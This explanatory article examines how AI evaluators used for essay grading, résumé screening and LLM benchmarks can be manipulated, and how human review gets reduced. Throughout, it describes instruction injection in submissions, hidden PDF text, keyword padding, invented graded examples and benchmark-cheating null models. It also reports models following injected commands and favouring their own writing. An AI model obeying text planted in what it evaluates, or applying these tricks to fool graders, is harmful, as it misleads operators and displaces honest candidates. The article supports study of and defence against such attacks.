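# How AI evaluation without human review can be manipulated, and where human review should remain

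## What is an AI evaluation step without human review, and how does it work?

An AI evaluation step is the point in a workflow where a model, called the AI evaluator, judges a submission and its verdict decides what happens next. The submission may be an exam essay, a job application, a research paper or a social media post. The verdict may be a score, a rank, or a yes or no. The submitter is the person, firm or program whose work the evaluator judges.

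Research on machine grading dates back to the 1960s, and the early systems mainly captured surface features of a text (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*). Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can also assess argument and content, using the same written criteria that a human grader gets. Schools, employers and platforms have begun to give machines judgements that used to need a human reader. Meta, for example, has been replacing human content moderators.

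Human review means that a person examines the submission itself, not only the verdict, and can change the outcome. By this definition, a manager who approves a list of scores has not reviewed anything, and many workflows that involve a person have no human review.

### From file to decision

Suppose an applicant uploads a CV as a PDF, and the employer's software extracts the text. A PDF can contain text that the software extracts but the displayed page does not show, so the AI evaluator and a human reader may receive different text. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) detected such hidden text by using a second model to compare images of the pages with the extracted text and flag whatever appeared only in the latter.

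The software then joins the extracted text to a set of instructions and sends both to the model as a single input. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ submissions, $C$ is the context (instructions, scoring criteria, perhaps a few worked examples), $P_\theta$ is the model and $R$ is the verdict. With $n = 1$ the model gives one submission an absolute score. With $n = 2$ it compares a pair, and with more it ranks the whole set. The formula keeps $X$ and $C$ neatly apart. In practice both reach the model as text in the same input, and nothing in the arrangement guarantees that only $C$ will act as instructions.

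The Estonian exam study by Karjus and colleagues documents a complete working example. It used essays from the 2024 trial run of a national digital exam, 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders, each scored by two human graders. The rubric, or written scoring guide, has nine criteria worth 0 to 3 points each, for a maximum of 27. The model graded each essay nine times, once per criterion. In the ninth-grade version, the input described the student's task, named the criterion to grade, explained what earns three points, two, one or none, asked for some reasoning and a score, and ended with the essay. The total is the sum of the nine scores.

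What comes out of the model is still only text. Software has to pull the number out of it, and may also average several runs or recalibrate the scale. Then a rule turns the number into a consequence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a typical rule for hiring. In one use case from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a recruitment tool computes a "fit" score for every candidate, emails a rejection to everyone below a minimum pass mark, and ranks the rest from highest to lowest. (A form that asks whether applicants may legally work in the UK, and turns away those who answer no, is a different thing. It enforces a fixed rule and evaluates nothing.)

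The choice between a pass mark and a ranking matters because AI graders can be more generous than human ones. In the Estonian tests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the twelfth-graders' essays 4.68 points higher on average than the human graders, whose average was 13.92. If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but many essays that the human graders would have failed would meet a fixed pass mark.

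### How human review shrinks

In the simplest arrangement, no person takes part in the evaluation. For example, a job applicant can receive an automatic rejection email without anyone at the employer having read the application.

In other workflows, a person reviews only some of the cases, selected by a routing rule that often depends on the AI's own verdict. A hiring manager reads applications from the candidates the AI has passed, and a moderator reads the posts it has flagged. For exams, Karjus and colleagues suggest, among other options, that the machine could score everything first so that human assessors can concentrate on borderline cases and those where scores disagree. These designs save a great deal of reading, but a confident wrong verdict goes uncorrected if the case isn't sent to a person. A job applicant who inflates a score will still have their application read by a person,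 but a student who inflates an essay's score to nearly full marks can avoid human review because the essay is no longer borderline.

A random audit avoids this because people review cases chosen at random, whatever verdict the AI gave. A submitter therefore cannot arrange to avoid review. But people don't read most submissions, so an audit is better at measuring how often the evaluator errs than at catching any particular error.

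In nominal review, a person signs off the verdict without examining the submission. Outsiders will find this form the hardest to spot because the records show a human decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and also gives the hiring manager every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all of the scores, but in practice starts with the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls those rejections "rubber-stamped" and treats them as fully automated. One candidate can therefore get a real review while another in the same hiring round gets none. Most employers the ICO dealt with believed that their tools only supported human decisions, yet they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when applications piled up. Automation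 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little checking, also makes managers more likely to rely on the scores.

The ICO also gives an example of human review that would satisfy it, in which a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, has the CVs to hand, and then decides on each candidate. That is close to reading every application, which employers bought the tool to avoid.

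### Which errors come to light

A false pass is a submission that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and a false fail is one that it wrongly rejects. The usual standard for judging whether the evaluator was wrong is the decision that careful human reviewers would have reached on the same criteria, although they also disagree with each other.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants for 50 interview slots, careful readers would have picked a particular 50 people, and the evaluator picks 35 of them.

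| | Invited to interview | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 that careful readers would pick | 35 | 15 (false fails) |
| Not among them | 15 (false passes) | 935 |

The interviewers meet all 15 false passes and will probably recognise most of them, but nobody meets the 15 false fails. These are about one in 63 of the 950 rejected applicants, all of whom received the same email. The employer sees only the 50 invited applicants, and on that evidence the tool looks decent.

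When the number of places is fixed, each false pass also causes a false rejection, because the applicant takes a place from someone who should have had it. If a few of the 15 false passes were applicants who padded their CVs for the AI, an interviewer may well notice. But the honest applicants they displaced stay rejected, and no one knows who they were.

Exams work the other way around. Students can appeal an unfairly low mark but have little reason to report an unfairly high one. In Estonia's regular upper secondary exam, which people grade, there were 69 appeals for 7,220 essays in 2023 and 96 for 7,672 essays in 2024, according to figures that the exam authority gave Karjus and colleagues. The score went up in 51% of the 2023 appeals and 60% of the 2024 appeals. Appeals therefore reveal some false fails, but mostly not the undeserved high marks that a cheating student wants.

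### Why organisations remove reviewers, and how many have

The first reason to automate evaluation is volume. The ICO's *Key findings* mentions a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 800 hours to read them, or about 20 working weeks. Employers told the ICO that automation had helped them hire faster. Automated evaluation can also be cheap. Karjus and colleagues spent about $20 to have GPT-4.1 grade the whole set of ninth-grade essays, which is under three cents an essay even with nine passes over each.

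Consistency is the more principled reason for leaving evaluation to AI. Two people grade each essay in the Estonian upper secondary exam without seeing each other's scores, and a third steps in when the two differ by more than 30%. That happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. A single AI evaluator applies roughly the same standard to everyone, which is an improvement if the standard is sound, but its mistakes, and any tricks that work on it, repeat across the entire pool.

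Figures for how many teachers use AI cover much more than grading. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the share of teachers using AI in their work at all rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, based on EdWeek Research Center surveys. Grading is much rarer. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), which surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers in March and April 2025, found that 16% used AI for it, making it one of the least frequent uses. The OECD's 2024 teacher survey found that an average of 36% of teachers across its member countries had used AI in their work, and Euronews (2025) reports that 26% of teachers who use AI assess or mark with it. Together, these figures imply that about one teacher in eleven does so. The OECD data are two years old, and the OECD thinks use has probably grown since.

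Schools have given teachers little guidance on using AI to grade. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that 18% of 2,069 US teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 had received any formal guidance. K-12 Dive reports from the same survey that nearly 60% had no guidance on using AI to grade or give feedback. Individual teachers therefore largely decide whether anyone rereads the essay.

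SHRM, an American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 39% of their organisations used AI in HR, as did 60% of the largest. Some 27% used it in recruiting, where screening and matching résumés were among the most common uses. European firms seem more cautious: Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* show that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used any AI in 2025, and 11.8% used it to analyse written language, which is a rough ceiling for automated CV reading. AI in recruiting can also mean something harmless, such as writing job adverts. In a German survey by the staffing firm Randstad and the ifo economic research institute in the third quarter of 2025, 70% of the firms using AI in recruiting had it write job adverts and 55% had it place them (Randstad, 2025).

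None of these percentages shows how often a person reads the submission. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* comes closest. It draws on over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concludes that many of those automating recruitment are probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so the finding doesn't give a national rate. Firms willing to talk to their regulator are probably not the most careless, so the practice may be more common among other employers.

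### Why accuracy on honest work is the wrong test

Operators usually check an evaluator by measuring how well it agrees with human ratings, as Al Masoud and colleagues note. The Estonian evaluators did reasonably well on that test. Their totals for ninth-grade essays differed from the average of the two human scores by 2.66 to 4.24 points out of 27, depending on the model, with GPT-4.1 at 2.94. These differences are ordinary error, meaning that the evaluator scores some essays too high and others too low, and students don't influence which.

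A manipulator can choose the direction of an AI evaluator's error. Karjus and colleagues took 100 of the ninth-grade essays at random and added one sentence to each demanding full marks. This is called instruction injection (text in a submission that tells the AI evaluator what verdict to give). GPT-4.1's scores rose by 6.43 points on average, more than twice its typical error on honest work. Every essay's score went up, by between 2 and 16 points. The researchers describe the test as small. It used a single model from April 2025 and a prompt with no protection against such sentences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

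The accuracy figure has this problem whatever the size of the effect. A test set of honest essays contains no injected sentences, so good agreement on it could not have revealed the weakness. Adding a realistic number of manipulated submissions barely helps. Suppose an evaluator reaches the right verdict on 90% of honest submissions, and 10 in every 1,000 submissions are manipulated and fool it every time. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 89.1%, a difference that most operators would put down to chance. The number of manipulated submissions may also grow, because submitters talk to each other and copy tricks that work. To learn how the evaluator handles manipulation, an operator has to test it separately on submissions built to mislead and keep that result apart from the average.

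## How can a submission change the verdict without being any better?

In the Estonian experiment, adding a sentence that demanded full marks raised every essay's score, although the sentence added no argument and corrected no spelling. A human grader would know that the student wrote it, because the rubric comes from the exam board and the essay comes from the student. A language model receives both as one text and can tell them apart only by wording and layout. Submitters can exploit this weakness, but they can also raise scores in ways that don't depend on it.

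### Instructions in the submission

Only an employer may waive a job requirement. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) treat instruction injection as a failure to enforce this limit, since a résumé should count as evidence about the applicant but should not change the screening rules. They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles. Without protection, the models followed instructions embedded in résumés about 96% of the time. Marking off the résumé text in the prompt and stating who could change the rules could reduce the rate to below 6%, though the effect varied by model and setting.

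The models also followed instructions from insiders who had no authority to make exceptions, about 65% of the time without protection and 1% with it. So the weakness extends beyond applicants and hidden text. An unprotected model responds more to the content of a request than to its source.

The explanation attached to a verdict is not a reliable way to detect manipulation. Roy and colleagues found that after a successful attack, the decision, the ratings of individual qualifications and the stated reasons could contradict each other, but such contradictions also appeared when the decision hadn't changed.

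### False evidence and hidden text

In data injection, the submitter gives no commands but adds keywords or invented experience, and the evaluator gives credit for them, as the operator asked it to do. Separating the résumé from the instructions doesn't help, because a false list of skills appears where real skills would. More than 90% of the hidden injections that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés contained no instructions.

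Hidden text in an application reaches the machine, but an interviewer can't see it on the page and ask about it, as they might with a visible lie. It can conceal either type of injection, a command or a list of keywords. It also takes little inside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant who knows that employers screen automatically but has never seen the system, its prompt or the software that extracts the text. Some PDFs contain invisible text by accident, so a detector has to tell these artefacts from deliberate hiding.

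### Features that earn points regardless of merit

Some submissions score well because of features that have little to do with quality. The best-known examples are length and style, which first caused problems in automatic benchmarks, where one language model grades the answers of others. Developers advertise their rankings on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to cheat. By 2024, researchers had found that length and style affected the graders' verdicts, and some benchmarks had added corrections.

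In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far deliberate cheating could go by entering a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, in three benchmarks. A human judge would have given it no credit. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 compared each entrant's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. The null model had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified honest entry. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best honest entry scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best honest entry scored 8.96.

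The null model succeeded by confusing the evaluator about where the question and the competing answers began and ended, so it was much closer to instruction injection than to flattery. Earlier fixed answers that confidently praised their own accuracy and completeness won less than 1% of comparisons. The experiment doesn't settle whether a confident tone could decide a close comparison between two real answers.

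The null model's short text also raised its score. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, but the correction meant to remove the effect of answer length favoured short answers and added almost ten points.

Later work suggests that evaluators have become harder to fool with standard attacks but can still be manipulated. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, attacked a commercial AI judge on Alibaba's cloud platform. Standard attacks had limited effect, but attacks the researchers had optimised still changed the results.

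There is better evidence that AI evaluators reward text written by a language model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 real résumés from before such models came into wide use. They had each model rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it. The same model then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own. After statistical controls for writing quality, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own text.

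That percentage is the gap between two probabilities. GPT-4o's 82% means that it picks its own summary in about 91 of 100 equally good pairs and the human-written one in 9. The controls rely on measurable properties such as word count and tone, so they could miss something that makes the model's summary better. To check for this, Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to compare summaries. The three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries even where the human judges had preferred the human-written ones.

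Much of this "self-preference" may be a general preference for machine-written summaries, which fits the results at least as well. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were weaker and mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12 to 15.5 points after controls, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's text over its own. When human judgements of quality served as the standard, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. If the preference is general, an applicant gains more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

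To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists. Each pool held five candidates in two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the evaluating model, and the model picked four of the ten. The versions with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. But half of every simulated pool used human-written summaries. As more real applicants use language models, each gains less of an advantage because fewer competitors are without one. The researchers also used models from around 2024 and showed them only the summaries when measuring the bias, so the size of the effect on today's complete applications is uncertain.

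An applicant can benefit from this bias without being better qualified or meaning to deceive anyone. In a second version of the experiment, the models only polished the existing summaries, as many applicants ask them to do, and most of the models still preferred the text they had revised.

An AI evaluator can also reward a submission for sharing its mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models chose the same wrong option, the grader counted the answer as correct. Graders consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often most for models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A student who copies from a model similar to the grader could benefit in the same way, while a student who correctly disagrees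 with the grader would lose marks.

### Repeated attempts

A submitter who can see scores can try variations and keep whatever raises them. Zheng and colleagues wrote text by hand that had a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and an automated search guided by the evaluator's responses raised that to 86.5%. The search also raised the score from 67.2 to 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and from 7.75 to 9.55 on MT-Bench. It used a public set of questions, and the gains carried over to benchmark questions that the researchers treated as secret, so keeping the benchmark questions private would not have prevented them.

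Most job applicants get one attempt and never see a score, but they can rehearse on a public model and hope that the employer's model behaves similarly. A student whose school provides an automatic practice grader can get as many scores as they like. Hiding the scoring rule only helps for a while. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that information leaks, and that outsiders can learn a lot about a rule by watching who gets accepted. Secrecy can also favour insiders who know how the system works.

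### When manipulation pays

Whether a submitter bothers with any of this depends on what a better verdict is worth and what it costs to get. Hardt and colleagues describe the choice as a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule $f$ that labels every possible submission $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). The second, called Contestant, has a submission $x$ and may change it to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$. Contestant picks the $x'$ that gives the largest value of

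$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

Going from rejected to accepted is worth $1 - (-1) = 2$, so a rejected submitter makes the change only if it costs less than 2. When the verdict is a score or rank, the submitter likewise changes $x$ to $x'$ whenever the gain in the verdict's value exceeds the cost. Jury, however, wants its verdict to be right about the original $x$. For example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better, and uses the number of books to decide admissions. Books are fairly cheap, so parents buy them and leave them unread, and the number no longer predicts how well children will do.

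The numbers in this example are invented. An essay gets a score from 0 to 100 and deserves to pass if its honest score is at least 60. Passing is worth 2 units of effort to the student. Padding the essay with features the evaluator rewards takes 0.1 units for each extra point, while injecting an instruction takes 0.2 units in total and produces any score the student wants.

| Honest score | Pass mark 60, padding possible | Pass mark 80, padding possible | Pass mark 80, injection possible |
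|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fails (padding would cost 3) | Fails (padding would cost 5) | Injects for 0.2, passes |
| 50 | Pads for 1, passes | Fails (padding would cost 3) | Injects for 0.2, passes |
| 70 | Passes | Pads for 1, passes | Injects for 0.2, passes |
| 85 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With a pass mark of 60, the student on 50 wrongly passes. Raising the mark to 80 prevents this, because padding up to 80 isn't worthwhile for anyone with an honest score below 60. Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of cost functions like this one, Jury can learn a rule with close to the best possible accuracy. But the higher mark is accurate only if good students pad too. A student on 70 who refuses to pad now fails, despite deserving to pass.

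A higher pass mark is no defence against injection. If injection can give any essay any score for 0.2, every student who needs it will use it, wherever the mark is set. Jury can then only accept everybody or reject everybody, unless it can recognise the manipulation itself.

Real injections often fail, but they can still be worth trying. One that works 30% of the time is worth $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ on average, three times its cost in this example. That assumes no penalty for a failed attempt, which is realistic if nobody reads the submissions. A penalty of 1 for each failed attempt would lower the average by 0.7, making the attempt a net loss.

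Some people are more tempted to manipulate an evaluation than others. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, and real improvement, which takes more effort but is more reliable. Those close to the threshold choose manipulation. When improvement takes enough effort, everyone who acts at all does the same. Moving the threshold changes who is close to it but not this pattern, which depends on how much effort the two options take and how effective they are.

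### Gaming and real improvement

A student who studies harder also changes $x$ to $x'$, and no school wants to prevent that. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish effort an evaluator wants to encourage from effort that only raises the score. This distinction depends on the evaluator's purpose. For example, a well-written summary matters in an application to write advertisements but is nearly irrelevant in an application to drive a lorry.

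Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, while an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. Cheating raises either mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating on the test and 40 minutes of copying homework, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by weighting the two marks suitably.

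If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only $2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5$ of an hour, or 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme can then make studying worthwhile, as long as higher marks never lead to a worse grade. The student can always replace an hour of study with less than an hour of cheating and copying.

Studying was the better choice in the first case because it raised both marks, but an injected instruction can do that too. If an hour spent on injection added 3 points to both marks, 40 minutes of it would replace an hour of study, and no weighting of the marks would make studying the better choice. The Estonian evaluator graded nine criteria separately, but an instruction to give full marks applies to all nine. Extra criteria therefore protect much less against a trick that raises every mark than against one that raises a single mark,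 such as adding length.

Judging people repeatedly makes honest effort more attractive, since a skill lasts and a trick has to work again each time. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), a person never chooses improvement if

$$(1 - \beta\gamma)\,c^+ > c^-$$

where $c^+$ is the cost of a unit of improvement and $c^-$ the cost of a unit of gaming. The factors $\beta$ and $\gamma$, both below 1, reflect how far ahead the person looks and how much of the improvement lasts. If both are 0.9 and a unit of improvement costs 5, its effective cost drops to 0.95. Gaming that costs 2 a unit would be the better deal in a single evaluation but not in a long series. This helps a school, which sees the same students for years, more than an employer who sees most applicants once. It doesn't help either of them if gaming costs almost nothing.

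### Why one trick can work on every case

One human reader may fall for a confident tone while the next finds it irritating, and the submitter doesn't know who will read the file. When one model judges everyone, that uncertainty disappears, and submitters only need to find a trick once. (The same is true of repairs. An operator who fixes the weakness fixes it for every case, which nobody can do with a hundred human readers.)

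Asking the same model several times and taking a vote adds little. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of $N$ evaluators is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model on forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and as a group they were no more accurate than one copy alone.

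Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models matched about 60% of the time on average, against a third for random guessing. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. An operator who picks the two best models on the market may therefore find that one is a rather poor check on the other.

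*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) seems to point the same way, reporting correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. But part of that correlation is built into the measure, because every model's error is its distance from the same outcome. Two independent forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that "too much" agreement can only be judged against a baseline. If some questions are hard, models will fail on them together without having influenced each other or shared any training. Comparing wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem, though some wrong options are more tempting than others.

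The same caution applies to hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably poor candidates, so the 20% isn't a count of errors. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews. An applicant who successfully manipulated that model would get interviews at all 20 firms.

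A firm may benefit from adopting the most accurate model available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that when many firms make this choice, everyone can be worse off overall than with noisier evaluators who err independently. Human reviewers aren't fully independent, though. Roy and colleagues cite field experiments in the United States and India that found discrimination in human screening, and prejudices that reviewers share make their errors correlated. Still, Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks that found much more variety among people's responses than among those of different language models.

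All these studies measure errors on honest material. They make it plausible that a trick that fools one model would fool another, but they don't test this, and the evidence from actual attacks is less uniform.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Until recently, hardly anyone had collected that evidence. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their 2026 survey of AI-judge security and selected 45. Earlier surveys of AI judges, some covering hundreds of papers, mentioned security briefly or not at all.

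The broadest test comes from Li and colleagues, who tried 15 attacks on tasks ranging from translation to mathematics. They took answers they knew were bad and checked whether an attack raised the score or made the bad answer beat a good one. Every prompt they tested was clear and well structured, yet some were much easier to manipulate than others. No family of models resisted every attack. JudgeLM-13B, a relatively small model trained for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate, while GPT-4o had the smallest average increase in scores. The two measures can differ because attacks may often raise a model's scores but only slightly, and a small increase may not change a decision. Models built for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent advantage.

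An attack success rate therefore describes only the model, prompt and set of attacks tested. An operator can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to manipulate, or that a test result will still hold after the prompt changes. The form of the verdict also affects the result. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail, and that when a model compared two résumés, its choice could depend on which one came first.

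## How easily can student essays and research papers be made to score higher?

Long before language models, automated graders could give top marks to nonsense. They counted surface features that tend to accompany good writing. E-rater, a system from the American testing company ETS, judged vocabulary partly by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation by the number and average length of the paragraphs. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes how he and three students set out in 2014 to show that a meaningless text with these features would still score well. They needed only four weekly meetings to write a program that turned one to three keywords into an essay of gibberish.

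Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a paid practice site for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. On a scale of 1 to 6, every essay got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6. Length helped, as 14 of those 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the 1,000-word limit.

ETS researchers responded with a filter for the nonsense essays that Perelman's Babel program generates. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reports that e-rater can flag these essays without harming a large set of genuine ones, and adds that they are only one way of gaming the system. Perelman thinks the filter solves the wrong problem, since nobody can run his program in an exam hall. He worries more about coaching, in which students memorise rare words and learn to pad their essays.

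How much a coached student would gain is less clear than the 38 essays suggest. When ETS researchers replaced 5% of the words in essays with longer, rarer ones, scores rose only modestly. But e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did, and ETS researchers named memorised passages as one possible reason. A human grader who notices that a memorised passage is slightly off topic may mark it down, while e-rater would score it higher for its tidy structure.

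In 2020, American pupils beat a much simpler grader. The learning platform Edgenuity marked short answers by looking for keywords. Its published rule gave 0% to an answer with none of the expected keywords and 100% to an answer with at least one. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* describes a boy who received 50 out of 100 for his first assignment within seconds (presumably it had more than one question). His mother, a history professor, worked out how the software graded. He then wrote two proper sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant, and got full marks each time.

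This is data injection, and Edgenuity's grading rule made it almost effortless. Teachers could review the grades, but students said their teachers didn't seem to. According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, more than 20,000 US schools used the platform, though short answers made up only a small part of the work. The trick therefore made many individual marks unreliable but probably had less effect on final grades.

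### Instructions in essays and exam answers

A page of gibberish is now unlikely to score well, because a language model can follow an argument. But a language model also responds to commands, which older graders did not. In the Estonian exam study by Karjus and colleagues, one sentence demanding full marks raised an unprotected GPT-4.1 grader's scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, or 24% of the scale.

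The gains ranged from 2 to 16 points, partly because an essay that already has 25 points can gain only 2. Without the sentence, GPT-4.1 gave the full set of ninth-grade essays an average of about 17.8 points, which leaves about 9 to gain. If the 100 essays in the test were typical, adding the sentence gained them roughly 70% of those remaining points.

For a student who can use a language model at home, having it write the essay is more effective. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade task, with guidance based on the public rubric, and then grade them. Nineteen got the full 27 points and one got 26, while GPT-4.1 gave real students' essays 18.2 on average. Human graders gave full marks only nine times across 764 student essays, and no essay got full marks from both of its graders.

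It's hard to say how much of this lead the model's essays deserved. No human graded them, and the model may have favoured its own style, as models did with the résumé summaries in the hiring experiments. The students also wrote under time pressure in a trial exam that some didn't take seriously. Still, the gap of almost 9 points is larger than the average gain from the injected sentence, and an essay written by a model contains no suspicious command that someone could find.

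*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), from Michigan State University, is the larger test of injection. It used 30 questions from subjects including chemistry, earth science, artificial intelligence and essay writing, with 100 real student answers to each. Five models graded the answers with and without added text. The researchers assumed a fairly ordinary cheat, who submits once without seeing the question in advance or knowing the rubric or the model, so the added text had to work on any question.

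They tried three kinds of text. The first was an instruction written by hand, which a student could do without any technical skill. The second was an instruction that another language model wrote and refined over several rounds, using scores from a test grader. The third was a long series of invented examples in which weak answers received full marks, with no command included.

Li, Filippov and colleagues used two measures. The attack success rate is the share of answers whose score went up:

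$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(f(a'_i) > f(a_i)\big)$$

Here $f(a_i)$ is the score of the original answer, $f(a'_i)$ is the score of the same answer with the added text, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the score rose and 0 if it didn't. The average score improvement is the mean of $f(a'_i) - f(a_i)$, divided by the range of the scale so that questions with different maximum marks are comparable.

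Suppose ten students answer a question worth 10 points. One trick raises only one answer's score, from 0 to 10, while another raises all ten scores by one point. Both tricks raise the average score by 10% of the scale, but the success rate, meaning the share of answers that score higher, is 10% for the first and 100% for the second. A student deciding whether to cheat would want to know both the average improvement and the success rate.

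Both measures have flaws. A model may give the same answer a different score when it grades it again, so some scores could rise by chance, and the success rate counts these as successes. The average is less affected because chance rises and falls largely cancel out. Answers that already have full marks can't score higher, which lowers both measures. They still suit the purpose better than the measure in an earlier study of attacks on graders, which counted any loss of accuracy as a success, even if the attack lowered a student's mark.

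The success rate averaged 56.9% across all models, subjects and kinds of text, but it varied widely, as the results for the handwritten instructions show. Each range in the table covers the study's four sets of questions.

| Grader | Answers whose score rose | Average change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | +40% to +83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% to 91% | +20% to +76% |
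| GPT-5-mini | 64% to 99% | +12% to +43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% to 92% | +11% to +34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% to 9% | −7% to +2% |

The instruction raised every answer's score when Llama was the grader but hardly any when Claude was, and it lowered the average score Claude gave on some questions. The researchers conclude that commercial models are generally more resistant than models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen. The table only partly supports this, since the handwritten instructions worked less often on the small Qwen model than on GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

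The invented examples worked best overall. They also worked on Claude, succeeding between 20% and 72% of the time depending on the set of questions. Schools often give an AI grader a few genuine graded answers to show it how strict to be, and a model can mistake a student's invented examples for genuine ones. A teacher would find a long list of other people's answers very odd, but no teacher reads the answers in this setting.

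The refined instructions did worse than the handwritten ones, and their results were less consistent. The model that wrote them received only a number after each attempt, with no explanation of why it failed. This is mildly reassuring about practice graders that show students only a score.

The Estonian gain of 24% of the scale is within the range for GPT-5-mini. Protective instructions and separate detection models reduced the Michigan State success rates, but not to zero. In both experiments the researchers added the text themselves, so the results show what a student could gain, but how many students try this is unknown.

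### Hidden prompts in research papers

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other researchers, who point out its strengths and weaknesses and recommend accepting or rejecting it. An editor or senior reviewer then decides whether to publish it. People are supposed to do all of this work, but a reviewer in a hurry can upload the manuscript to a chatbot and submit its output. The review is then treated as a person's judgment even though no person has examined the work.

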